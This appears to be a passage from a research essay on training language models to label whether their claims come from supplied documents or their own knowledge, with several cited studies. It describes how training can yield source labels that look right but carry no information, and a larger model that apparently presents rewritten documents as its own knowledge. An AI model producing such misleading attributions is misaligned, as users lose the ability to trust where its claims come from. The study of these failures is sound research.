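If models give poor labels, developers could train them to give better ones, but rewarding correct answers is unlikely to be enough. Khan and Bhuyan compared a Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. Two followed planted words about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points but probably not one of seven or more.

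Zhou and colleagues showed that training on the source statements themselves can work. Any similar study should include their control, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same examples but with the source statements shuffled, so that each answer came with a statement from another answer. This copy credited 22 per cent of the suggestions that had influenced its answers and 22 per cent of those that had not, a likelihood ratio of 1. It had learnt to write source statements in the right form, but they gave no information about whether a suggestion had influenced the answer.

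Such a model would sound more grounded without being so. The same could happen if developers rewarded labels for satisfying a human or automatic judge who did not compare them with the document. Shen and colleagues' training shows a milder version of this risk. They selected examples with correct answers and faithful citations, then kept those with the most convincing and concise sources. Training cut the rate at which the smaller Llama presented documents as internal knowledge from 14.3 to 5.4 per cent, but the larger one's rate fell only from 11.1 to 10.5 per cent. They suggest that the larger model may have learnt to prefer convincing sources, and so became more likely to rewrite unsatisfying documents in its own words.

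The safest training labels come from the text or from edited documents, and the best evidence that training worked comes from material unlike the training examples. Zhou and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-8B on longer passages, by other authors, that argued for false answers to science questions. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. For the labels proposed here, the hardest test would use claims that are familiar to the model but absent from its input, on subjects left out of training.

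Better labels may also lead people to trust them too much. Zhou and colleagues warn that if a model labels a claim as relying on none of the supplied information, a user could take that as proof that the claim came from the model's own knowledge. They recommend also rerunning the model, leaving out each piece of information in turn, when errors would have serious consequences.

A more drastic solution is to prevent the familiarity. For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in which a program had replaced most names of people, places and organisations with tags such as PERSON184. The same program hides the names in a user's question and documents, and restores them in the answer. A model trained this way could hardly add Kyoto to a report on Nintendo, because it would have learnt almost nothing about either name.

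These models could answer almost no factual questions from memory, but they used documents better than ordinary models of the same design. With passages from a Wikipedia search, a version with 1.7 billion parameters scored 63.4 per cent on trivia questions, compared with 52.8 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. It also declined to answer more often, 17 per cent of the time compared with 10 per cent. Cohen and colleagues had to train both kinds of model further for each type of question, and none had more than 3 billion parameters, so the method may not suit large general-purpose assistants. Such pairs could still be useful in the labelling test, because if only the ordinary model labelled the claim about Kyoto "stated in the input", the likely reason would be its familiarity with the names.

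### What a label could add

When a document is available, a careful checker with a text search can usually tell whether it supports a claim, so the model's label is at best a quick substitute. The label is more useful for questions that cannot be answered from the document.

The main question is whether the model used the document for a claim it already knew. Checking the text cannot settle this, and detectors based on word probabilities perform poorly on it. Abbas and colleagues note that the leading commercial models do not provide the probabilities these detectors need. Rerunning the model with each passage removed in turn works for some purposes, but it takes more computation as the number of passages grows.

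A model can label its answer in the same reply. The label could draw on the trace that Afendulev and colleagues found in the cache, and an outside checker cannot read that trace from the text. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that training can make such reports useful, even when the answer agrees with the information supplied.

A label could also separate knowledge from guesswork. A checker that has only the report on Nintendo can establish that the report mentions neither Kyoto nor the Leipzig warehouse, but not that the model has good reason to believe the claim about Kyoto and none to believe the one about the warehouse. The labels "known but not stated there" and "neither" would mark that difference if the model used them accurately.

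Finally, the document may no longer be available, for instance after an agent replaces a long history with a summary. A label the model writes afterwards can reflect only what the summary contains. If the model labels each claim while it still has the document, and the software saves the label with the claim, a later reader can see that the sales figure came from the report and the location of the headquarters did not.
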